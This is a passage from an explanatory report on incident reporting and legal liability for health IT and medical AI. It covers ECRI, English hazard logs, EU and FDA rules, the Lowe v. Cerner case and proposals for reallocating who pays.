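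There is little evidence on how much of a burden mandatory reporting would be. The Institute of Medicine's committee looked for proof that regulation would slow innovation in health IT and found nothing definitive either way. In the late 1990s the aviation scheme cost about $67 a report ($2 million for 30,000), which covered receiving and studying reports but not the time spent writing them. Cerner's support suggests that a large vendor could cope, but it is little guide to whether a company with twelve employees could. That uncertainty is a reason to keep the form short and limit the duty to serious events and faults that could cause them.

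This evidence favours the committee's approach of requiring vendors to report and keeping reporting voluntary for staff. The objections about blame and volume apply mostly to requiring reports from staff, and the argument about shared faults is mostly a reason to require them from vendors.

### Confidential schemes in use

Since Congress has not imposed that duty, most American reporting about exempt software is voluntary. The committee thought PSOs were the best place for users to send reports because the law keeps those reports confidential, though it wanted proof that PSOs worked. It also warned that too many identifying details can be removed from a report. Leaving out the product and version protects the hospital but makes the report much less useful for finding a fault in that product.

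The Joint Commission chose a voluntary approach for AI. In September 2025, it and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, published guidance that encourages hospitals to monitor their AI tools and to report safety events confidentially, for example through a patient safety organization. Hospitals do not have to follow the guidance to be accredited.

ECRI has run a free and confidential network for reporting problems with medical devices since 1972. In August 2026 it added a way to report wrong outputs and unsafe behaviour by AI tools, including errors that somebody caught in time. ECRI investigates each report and shares its findings with the sender. If it confirms a risk, it can alert manufacturers, hospitals and regulators. Its role is close to the investigative one that the committee imagined, except that ECRI cannot make a vendor answer its questions.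 ECRI also runs a PSO that has collected more than 8 million safety reports of all kinds.

In November 2026 ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a way to measure how AI devices perform in hospitals over time. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that he was looking for hospitals to take part but gave no timetable or contract value. The project could find problems that reporting misses, because it would not depend on anyone noticing an error.

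Schabacker also doubted that requiring a clinician to check every AI reading offers much protection. If the clinician only glances at the X-ray, the hospital doesn't know how many serious errors get through. He wanted hospitals to decide in advance who has the authority to intervene when a tool goes wrong.

### Hazard logs in England

England's health service has two compulsory standards that require safety work on health IT before any incident has happened. DCB0129 applies to the organisation that makes the software, and DCB0160 to the hospital or practice that puts it into use. Each organisation must name a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in managing this kind of risk. Each must also keep a hazard log, which is a list of the ways the software could harm a patient, with the estimated likelihood and severity of each harm and the measures that reduce the risk.

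One entry for the invented hospital might read "allergy recorded only in a scanned letter, so no alert appears". The safety officer would have to rate the hazard and choose a control, such as making one person responsible for copying allergies from letters into the proper field. The manufacturer passes its safety case to the hospital, which must then consider how its own wards and routines change the risks. The standards divide the work sensibly, because each organisation assesses the part it knows best.

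A hazard log can only include hazards that somebody has thought of. Few people would have predicted that a change to a drug's internal code would make the thyroid alert slowly disappear. A log can also become paperwork that nobody opens after the launch. When the BBC surveyed acute hospital trusts in 2024, about half reported problems with electronic records that could affect patients. The standards clearly did not prevent these problems, but nobody knows how many there would have been without them.

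Hazard logs complement incident reports by helping the safety officer see what to correct. If a reported hazard is already in the log, its control failed, and if it isn't, the log was incomplete.

### European deadlines

The European Union requires manufacturers to report incidents, and its rule covers more decision aids than the American one. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is generally a device. The heart-risk score that the FDA does not regulate would probably be regulated in Europe.

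Under the European regulation, a manufacturer must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days for a death or an unexpected serious deterioration in someone's health, and two days for a serious threat to public health. In the United States manufacturers usually have 30 days. The European definition of an incident includes user errors that the product's design encourages, so a user's mistake does not by itself exempt the manufacturer from reporting. National authorities must encourage clinicians and patients to report, but the regulation does not require them to. The Institute of Medicine proposed much the same division between mandatory and voluntary reporting.

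Manufacturers must also report a statistically significant rise in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents if it could change the balance of benefit and risk. This requirement suits software that estimates probabilities, because a single wrong estimate doesn't prove that the software is faulty, but a rise in incidents may. However, manufacturers can detect a rise only if they learn of the incidents.

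Article 73 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate duty to report serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems. For AI that is a medical device, this duty covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and injuries are still reported under the medical device rules. A skin-cancer program that works worse for one ethnic group might have to be reported under the AI Act as possible discrimination, even if nobody could show that it had harmed a particular patient. As passed in 2024, the Act was to apply its high-risk rules to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028.

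### The FDA's questions about generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA again considered what should happen after a product goes on sale, in a discussion paper titled *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. This time the products were devices built on generative AI, such as systems that talk with patients or doctors. According to the FDA's page for the paper, it is not guidance and changes no rules. It contains 26 questions (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*).

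The FDA is considering a risk scale based on how independently software acts and how badly a wrong output could hurt someone. The levels of independence run from offering information, to directing an action, to acting under supervision, to acting alone. The agency recognises that a product's place on the scale may change. A chatbot can begin a conversation with general information and end it by telling a patient what to do.

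The FDA might assess generative AI devices before sale somewhat as medical schools assess doctors, with standard tests of knowledge and safe behaviour followed by some confirmation in clinical conditions. This could involve running the software alongside ordinary care without letting it affect any patient. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists repeated testing, clinicians' checks on samples of output, and surveillance for falling performance among the monitoring options.

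The exchange makes sense only if the monitoring works, and for rare errors that takes a great deal of checking. Suppose a tool makes a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 answers. A clinician who reviews 300 answers has about a 26% chance of seeing even one:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 answers. By then, the company that supplies the underlying language model may have updated it, so the early answers would have come from a version of the product that no longer exists. Katten, a law firm, notes that manufacturers may have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own.

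The FDA has not said who would do this work, and asks how to divide it among manufacturers, hospitals, clinicians and professional bodies. The agency also hasn't said whether it has the legal power to require the work. Lenz thinks the proposals for monitoring after sale may need new authority, and notes that the agency has offered this kind of bargain for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

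The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing doctors and hospitals wanted the agency to make developers responsible for safety and performance, because developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. This repeats the argument for a vendor's duty. It is persuasive about testing but less so about monitoring, since developers cannot see what happened to a patient unless the hospital tells them.

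Businesses worried mainly about the effects of getting the rules wrong. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two-part scale but warns that a system that is too strict or too lax could delay useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber also wants the FDA to leave alone software that the law does not define as a device. The AMA, which represents American doctors, has called for oversight in proportion to risk.

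The FDA has made draft guidance on generative AI a priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The law firm Covington (2026) points out that the discussion paper does not settle which generative tools are devices. Unless the FDA or Congress settles this, a company whose AI scribe leaves an allergy out of a note may have no duty to report the omission or to look for others like it.

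## Who is liable when software contributes to harm

A patient can sue a software vendor over a fault the vendor never had to report to the FDA. But to win, the patient has to show who was responsible, and in many of the cases described so far, a doctor, a hospital and a vendor all contributed to the injury.

An invented case shows how the law divides liability. A man of 74 with failing kidneys comes into hospital with a clot in his leg. The record system's dose calculator suggests 80 mg of enoxaparin, a blood thinner, twice a day. That is the usual dose for his weight, but the kidneys clear the drug, and a patient with kidneys as weak as his should normally have one injection a day. The vendor designed the calculator to look up the kidney test, but a month earlier the hospital's laboratory changed the test's code and nobody updated the calculator. When the calculator finds no result, it gives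 the dose for healthy kidneys without a warning. The doctor accepts the dose, although the kidney result is elsewhere in the chart. Four days later the patient has a bleed in his brain. He survives, but with weakness in one arm and one leg.

### What the patient would have to prove

The claim against the doctor is for negligence, so the patient must show that the doctor owed him a duty of care, fell below the standard of care, and so caused the injury. Nobody would dispute the duty. A breach of the standard is harder to prove because, as Mello and Guha (2024) explain in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, courts generally judge a doctor by what other specialists would have done. One expert would testify that any careful doctor checks the patient's kidneys before prescribing this drug, and another would reply that careful doctors use the calculator because it is supposed to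 make that check for them.

The hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and it may also have been negligent itself, for example by not testing the calculator after the laboratory changed the code. Mello and Guha describe a similar claim, *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, in which patients alleged that the hospital had failed to update the software on a surgical microscope. Because that software handled administrative functions, the patients could sue for ordinary negligence instead of medical malpractice. The type of claim can affect how much a patient is awarded, since some states cap malpractice awards.

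Claims against the developer involve a different body of law, product liability. In its strict form, a manufacturer is liable for injuries caused by a defective product even if it took all reasonable care, though some states, including Virginia, still require negligence. A product can be defective because of a manufacturing error in a single copy, a dangerous design, or inadequate warnings. Copies of a program are normally identical, so software disputes are mostly about design and warnings.

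American courts have not agreed that software is a product, and most decisions have suggested that computerised information is not, according to a law firm's review, Hogan Lovells' *LS&HC Horizons 2023* (2023). If a court does apply product law, most states also require the patient to show that the injury was foreseeable and that a reasonable, safer design was available. A safer design is easy to show for the calculator, which could refuse to suggest a dose when it finds no kidney result, but much harder to show for a machine-learning device. Mello and Guha found that patients struggle when they can show only that the software made an error and not how or why. A patient could propose better training data, but would then have to show that the device would have got their case right with it.

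The vendor's most likely defence to a failure-to-warn claim is the learned-intermediary doctrine, which courts developed for prescription drugs. A drug company normally has to warn the doctor, not the patient, because the doctor can weigh the risks. A software vendor can likewise argue that a trained clinician stands between the software and the patient. This argument is reasonable when the vendor has told the clinician what the software can't do. In the invented case, nobody told the doctor that the software would treat a missing result as normal, so the doctor could not weigh that risk.

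Federal law also blocks state injury claims over certain devices that the FDA has reviewed. A decision aid exempt from device law has had no such review, so its vendor presumably can't use this defence. The exemption may therefore have left some vendors with fewer reporting duties but more exposure to lawsuits.

Finally, the patient must prove causation. People sometimes bleed on the correct dose too, and an American civil court asks whether the error more likely than not made the difference. Suppose 2% of patients like him have a serious bleed on the right dose and 5% on the wrong one (these figures are invented). The chance that the wrong dose caused a given bleed is then:

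(5% − 2%) ÷ 5% = 60%

That is over half, so he could win. If the wrong dose raised the risk only to 3.5%, the probability that the error caused his bleed would be about 43%, and he would lose unless he had other evidence. Yet among 1,000 patients given that dose, 35 would bleed, 15 of them because of the error, and none of the 35 could win on the statistics alone. Software that slightly raises a common risk for many people can therefore do much harm without anyone being able to prove a claim.

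### The order that started the next morning

A silent default like the calculator's led to *Ruby Lowe v. Cerner Corporation* (2022), decided by the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia. On 5 April 2016 the surgeon Alexandra Booth removed the gall bladder of Michael Taylor, who was 25 and had sleep apnoea, a condition in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. She wanted a sensor to measure his blood oxygen continuously until he went home and sound an alarm if it fell. At 4:34 pm she entered the order in Cerner's software, choosing "daily" from one menu and "once" from another.

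Choosing "once" set the start time to a default of 10 am the next day, which the hospital had chosen to fit its pharmacy's schedule. The order screen still showed 4:34 pm. The real start time appeared only on a later screen. The oxygen order was the last of 30 on that screen, and Booth could sign all 30 without scrolling. Nobody monitored Taylor's oxygen overnight. Staff also missed a vital signs check due at about 9 am, and at about 10:30 Booth found him unresponsive. He has brain damage and cannot walk or bathe on his own.

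Taylor's grandmother, Ruby Lowe, settled with the hospital and Booth's employer, then sued Cerner for $50 million. She alleged that Cerner had designed the software negligently and failed to warn users about the defects. In 2020 the trial judge rejected both claims before they could reach a jury. Yeary (2020), writing on a blog about drug and device law, stressed that the hospital had configured the system itself and used it for six years before the injury. Two of the three appeal judges overturned the trial judge's decision.

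| Question | Trial judge | Appeal majority |
|---|---|---|
| Who created the alleged defects? | Mostly the hospital, through its settings | Cerner had built in both the misleading display and the group signature |
| Had Cerner broken any standard? | No. Its software had government certification | A jury could find that it broke industry guides and users' reasonable expectations |
| Did Lowe have to rule out other causes? | Yes | No. An injury can have several legal causes |
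| Did Cerner have reason to warn users? | No. An earlier complaint was only about the colour of a field | A jury could find that it did, because the complaint described a delayed medicine |

Ross Koppel, one of Lowe's experts, had led the 2005 survey that found 22 ways an order-entry system could encourage errors. He relied on a usability protocol from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which treats poor feedback about automation as a root cause of mistakes. Another expert, Peter Elkin, relied on an industry group's principle of "forgiveness", meaning that software should help people avoid errors and recover from them easily. The majority accepted that guides like these can create a legal duty even though the government's certification did not include them.

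The complaint dated from 2009, when a doctor at another hospital reported that Cerner's software had changed the start time of a medicine, so a patient did not get it until the next day. Cerner's staff responded by making the real start time brighter on that hospital's screens. Cerner had learned of a fault that its other customers would have no easy way to discover.

The majority's rule on causation helps patients considerably. Lowe had to show only that Cerner's negligence was one necessary cause of the injury. Cerner could escape liability by blaming the staff only if it proved that their negligence alone caused the injury and that its own had not contributed "in the slightest degree". The same rule would help the man in the invented case, because the doctor's failure to look up his kidney result would not by itself clear the vendor.

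The dissenting judge, Wilkinson, thought Lowe had sued Cerner only because it could pay. His best point was that staff had already failed to act on a handwritten note from Taylor's anaesthetist asking for the same monitoring, so they might have missed a correct order from Booth too. He was less persuasive when he argued that one accident in six years could not show a defect. Late monitoring is easy to overlook when nobody is hurt, and staff report few of the errors they do notice.

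The court decided only that a jury could reasonably find the interface defective and sent the case back for trial, although Mello and Guha write that it upheld the claim. The opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts, and it applies Virginia law. The judges also treated the software as a product, apparently without anyone disputing that it was one. Lawyers for other patients can still use the opinion as a guide to the evidence they need, particularly a written usability standard and an earlier complaint.

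### What other courts have done

Mello and Guha screened 803 American court cases and found 51 decisions on software injuries, some of them outside health care. The medical cases involved software that managed care or resources (such as Cerner's), software that clinicians consulted about a decision, or software built into devices. In one device case, *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, someone made a mistake while reprogramming an infusion pump, and the patient received a lethal dose of morphine.

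*Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023) is closer to the invented case. A cardiac screening program gave a "normal" result for a young adult whose relatives had been born with heart defects. The doctors accepted it, and the patient died weeks later. The court let the claim against the doctors go to trial, on the argument that they should have questioned the result or reached the right answer themselves. It dismissed a claim of ordinary negligence against the developer because the developer was not a "healthcare provider" under state law and its licence agreement gave the doctors final responsibility for decisions.

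Other courts have allowed negligence claims against developers. In one nonmedical case, a court dismissed claims of defective design, reasoning that algorithms are not products and that liability might infringe free speech. Because there are so few decisions, a patient's chances of winning a claim may depend on the state where the injury happened and on a contract the patient has never seen.

### Contracts that move the bill

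Under a hold-harmless clause, a customer agrees not to make the vendor pay for certain losses, and often agrees to cover the vendor's costs if someone else sues. The clause does not normally stop an injured patient from suing the vendor, because the patient never signed it. But if a patient won $2 million from the vendor of a dose calculator, the hospital might have to reimburse the vendor. The vendor would then have little financial reason to change the calculator's default settings, and the hospital, which can't edit the code, would bear the cost.

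Koppel and David Kreda, a software designer, criticised these terms in 2009 in *JAMA*, a medical journal. According to Koppel, quoted in the news article *HIT Manufacturers Deserve More Liability for Medical Errors*, vendors argue that they cannot practise medicine, so it is up to clinicians to identify errors that faulty software causes. Koppel replied that clinicians cannot foresee some of those errors. He also objected to contract terms that stopped hospitals from disclosing software problems.

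The two authors wanted more than to let hospitals sue. According to Penn Medicine, they asked professional bodies to declare blanket clauses inconsistent with professional practice, and wanted legal standards that made it easier to disclose safety problems. CAP Today's *Newsbytes* (2011) reports that the American Medical Informatics Association, whose members work on clinical computing, later called hold-harmless clauses unethical. The author list in *Challenges in ethics, safety, best practices, and oversight regarding HIT vendors*, by Goodman, Berner and colleagues, shows that the task force behind that position included employees of GE Healthcare and Siemens as well as Koppel, so the criticism did not come only from the vendors' opponents.

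Federal rules now prevent vendors of certified record systems from silencing users, but customers still have to negotiate over who pays. Mello and Guha think hospitals are in a strong position to negotiate with AI developers, many of whom are competing for contracts and patient data. They suggest that the developer pay for errors in a model's output and the hospital for misuse or poor deployment. They also recommend terms that require the developer to carry a minimum amount of insurance and to give the hospital the information it needs to check the tool.

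This is fairer than a blanket clause, but it could be hard to apply. The dose calculator gave a wrong output because the hospital had not updated a code, and the vendor's design hid the problem. Each side could cite the half of the clause that favours it. A small practice may also have to sign the standard contract.

### Blame for following advice and for ignoring it

A doctor can face liability for either following or overriding software. The doctor in the invented case accepted a wrong suggestion. If the calculator had been right, and the doctor had overridden it and given too much, the patient's lawyer would use the same screen as evidence of carelessness. Mello and Guha note that a patient who sues a doctor must show that the decision to follow or depart from a model was unreasonable.

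*Sampson* shows the danger of following a program, but ignoring one is also dangerous, especially when it produces many needless warnings. Ridgely and Greenberg's *Too Many Alerts, Too Much Liability* examines this problem for drug interactions. In the Seoul emergency department, reviewers thought 340 of 355 overrides were justified, but a court would probably hear about one of the other 15. The log would show a clear warning and when the doctor dismissed it, while the jury would have to imagine the hundreds of irrelevant alerts that had led the doctor to dismiss warnings out of habit.

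Risk scores add another difficulty. Mello, in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, gives the fictional example of a program that alerts a nurse when it puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 25% or more. If the model is accurate, three in four patients who score exactly 25% do not have sepsis. A nurse who decides to wait with such a patient will usually be right, but the decision will look terrible if the patient does have sepsis.

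A tool may also miss a danger that the doctor notices. Kusterbeck quotes a warning that an AI tool might mark a patient with early sepsis as "OK to discharge" when an experienced emergency doctor can see that something is wrong. A doctor who records that observation and keeps the patient has a good defence, but one who follows the tool has to explain why they relied on it despite how the patient looked.

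Fear of liability under the malpractice standard could also push doctors towards the worse choice. Suppose a new tool disagrees with ordinary practice about ten patients and is right about eight (invented figures again). A doctor who follows the tool harms two patients, both by departing from what colleagues would do. A doctor who ignores it harms eight, but may be easier to defend because colleagues can testify that they would have done the same. This should change as a good tool becomes part of ordinary practice, and Mello and Guha suggest that courts may one day regard a failure to adopt such tools as harmful.

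### The European Union's new rules

European law is about to make claims against developers easier. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Liability is strict, so a patient does not have to show that the developer was careless. Under the basic test, as summarised by the European Parliament, the patient must prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused it.

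The new EU product liability directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on a local computer or as an online service. According to *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian guide for small firms (Januschewsky, 2026), a developer can be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to provide a security update while it still controls the software. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business.

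A patient who has some evidence for a claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose what it knows. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, notes that judges can also require a company to present the evidence in an understandable form. This matters for software because most patients could do little with thousands of pages of logs.

The court will also presume some things unless the company disproves them. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* lists three situations in which a product is presumed defective:

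- the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm
- the damage results from an obvious malfunction in normal use

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that the defect, the causal link or both are likely, and the court must then presume whatever the patient has shown to be likely.

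In a European court, the man with the brain bleed could ask for the calculator's specification and see how it treats a missing result. Bleeding is a typical effect of too much blood thinner, so he might not need the statistical argument about causation. The rule on complexity would help patients even more with machine-learning devices, because they might not have to explain how a model reached its answer. It would not help a patient who never suspects the software, such as one whose doctor was not shown an alert for a yearly thyroid test.

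The new rules will also take effect unevenly. They cover products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, a date that the EU corrected from 9 December. Much of the software now in hospitals is older, so courts may have to decide when an update amounts to a new product. By late summer, Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had completed their national laws, according to Reed Smith, which could find no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October. Januschewsky reports that Austria had a draft but, as of 4 December, no government bill before parliament. A directive normally creates duties for companies only through national law, so patients in countries that miss the deadline may have to rely on the old rules for longer.

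National laws will differ in ways that matter for AI. A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Germany keeps that defence for most products, while Finland does not allow it. The Finnish and Swedish drafts also seem to let patients use the rule on complexity more easily. According to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, business groups expect inconsistent laws to increase litigation, so they want the European Commission to clarify the presumptions.

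The directive does little for a patient who complains that a doctor or hospital used sound software carelessly. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to prove fault in claims about AI, including claims against its users, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and the case for new legislation. The Parliament is divided over bringing such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative," said a Green member who rejected the argument about innovation.

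### Whether liability keeps people quiet

A report about a mistake can help the injured patient's lawyer, which gives staff a reason not to write one. American law protects reports to Patient Safety Organizations for this reason. The Australian audits suggest that staff never notice most errors, so fear of lawsuits can't be the main reason so many go unreported. That fear may matter more for the errors staff do notice.

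Vendors have a similar problem with customers' complaints. In *Lowe*, a complaint from another hospital seven years before the injury became evidence that Cerner had reason to know of the danger. That risk might lead a company lawyer to favour keeping fewer records of complaints, or describing them as requests for cosmetic changes. However, the duty to warn penalises vendors for keeping complaints to themselves, which gives them a reason to share what they learn. The complaint hurt Cerner mainly because Taylor's surgeon had never received a warning. If Cerner had told all its customers that the displayed start time could be wrong, it would have had a much better defence to the failure-to-warn claim.

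Under the EU's disclosure rules, a company that refuses to produce evidence risks a presumption that its product is defective, which gives it a reason not to hide records after a lawsuit begins. But engineers who expect a court to read their messages may put less in writing. Reed Smith, a law firm, warns companies that even communications with their own in-house lawyers lack legal protection in many member states. Mandatory record-keeping would limit this reluctance to write things down, particularly if missing safety records could help prove a defect.

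Lawsuits also reveal information that reporting systems do not. Wilkinson complained that *Lowe* had produced 32,000 pages of documents and seven experts. The case also produced a detailed public account of how two menus, a default and a long list of orders combined to delay one patient's monitoring. Few incident reports are nearly as detailed. But the account appeared more than six years after the injury, at great expense, and many cases settle before a judge describes the facts.

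### Proposals for changing who pays

Reformers can change who pays, what a patient must prove, or both. The table compares four approaches by the incentives they would probably create.

| Approach | Effect on care | Effect on innovation | Effect on reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer liability | Vendors have more reason to fix shared faults | Small companies may leave the market or struggle to get insurance | Vendors may warn customers sooner but record less |
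| Shared enterprise liability, in which the hospital and vendor answer together | The patient has one claim, and both organisations gain from prevention | Hospitals may buy only from large vendors | Individual clinicians have less to fear, but the organisations may still be cautious |
| No-fault compensation | More injured patients get paid, but careless companies may not pay more | Costs are more predictable | Staff can help a patient claim without admitting fault |
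| Safe harbour, which protects anyone who meets a set standard | Care improves only if the standard is good | Companies know what they have to do | Depends on whether the standard requires reporting |

The argument for developer liability is strongest when one change by the vendor can protect many hospitals. Suppose 500 hospitals use the dose calculator, and each has a 1% chance a year of an injury that costs $1 million. The expected loss is $10,000 a year at each hospital and $5 million across all of them. If testing the calculator properly costs a hospital $20,000 a year, no hospital will save money by doing it. But if the vendor can add a message about the missing kidney result for $50,000, the savings in the first year are 100 times the cost. These numbers are invented, but faults in a screen's design often follow this pattern because the vendor can correct the code once for every hospital.

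Developer liability fits less well when the hospital chose the dangerous setting. It could also keep useful products off the market, as Wilkinson argues in dissent, noting that cars became safer through new technology as well as lawsuits. The concern is reasonable for order entry, which probably prevents more serious medication errors than it causes. It is weaker for a warning message, which a vendor can add cheaply without giving up the product.

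Shared enterprise liability would avoid much of the argument about whether the doctor, the hospital's settings or the vendor's code was to blame. The patient would make one claim, and the hospital and vendor would divide the cost afterwards. In *Lowe*, the family settled with the hospital under Virginia's limits on malpractice payments and then sued Cerner separately. A joint system would need a rule on whether those limits also applied to the vendor. If they did, severely injured patients could receive less than they can seek now.

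No-fault compensation goes further by paying injured patients whether or not anyone was careless. New Zealand already covers many treatment injuries this way. The man with the brain bleed would not need an expert on the calculator's design, but someone would still have to decide whether his treatment or his illness caused the bleed. The scheme would also need to charge vendors and hospitals according to the injuries they contribute to, or they would lose one reason to prevent those injuries. Setting those charges would require investigating the causes that most incident reports leave out.

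Whether a safe harbour is a good idea depends on what a vendor or clinician must do to qualify. Protecting any vendor with a government certificate would have been a mistake, because Cerner's software was certified for "safety-enhanced design" when Taylor was injured, and eClinicalWorks allegedly cheated to get its certificate. A narrower safe harbour could protect a clinician who recorded a sensible reason for following or rejecting a tool's advice. It could protect a vendor only if the vendor had promptly told every customer about a known fault. A vendor that only changed the colour of a field at the one hospital that complained would not have qualified.
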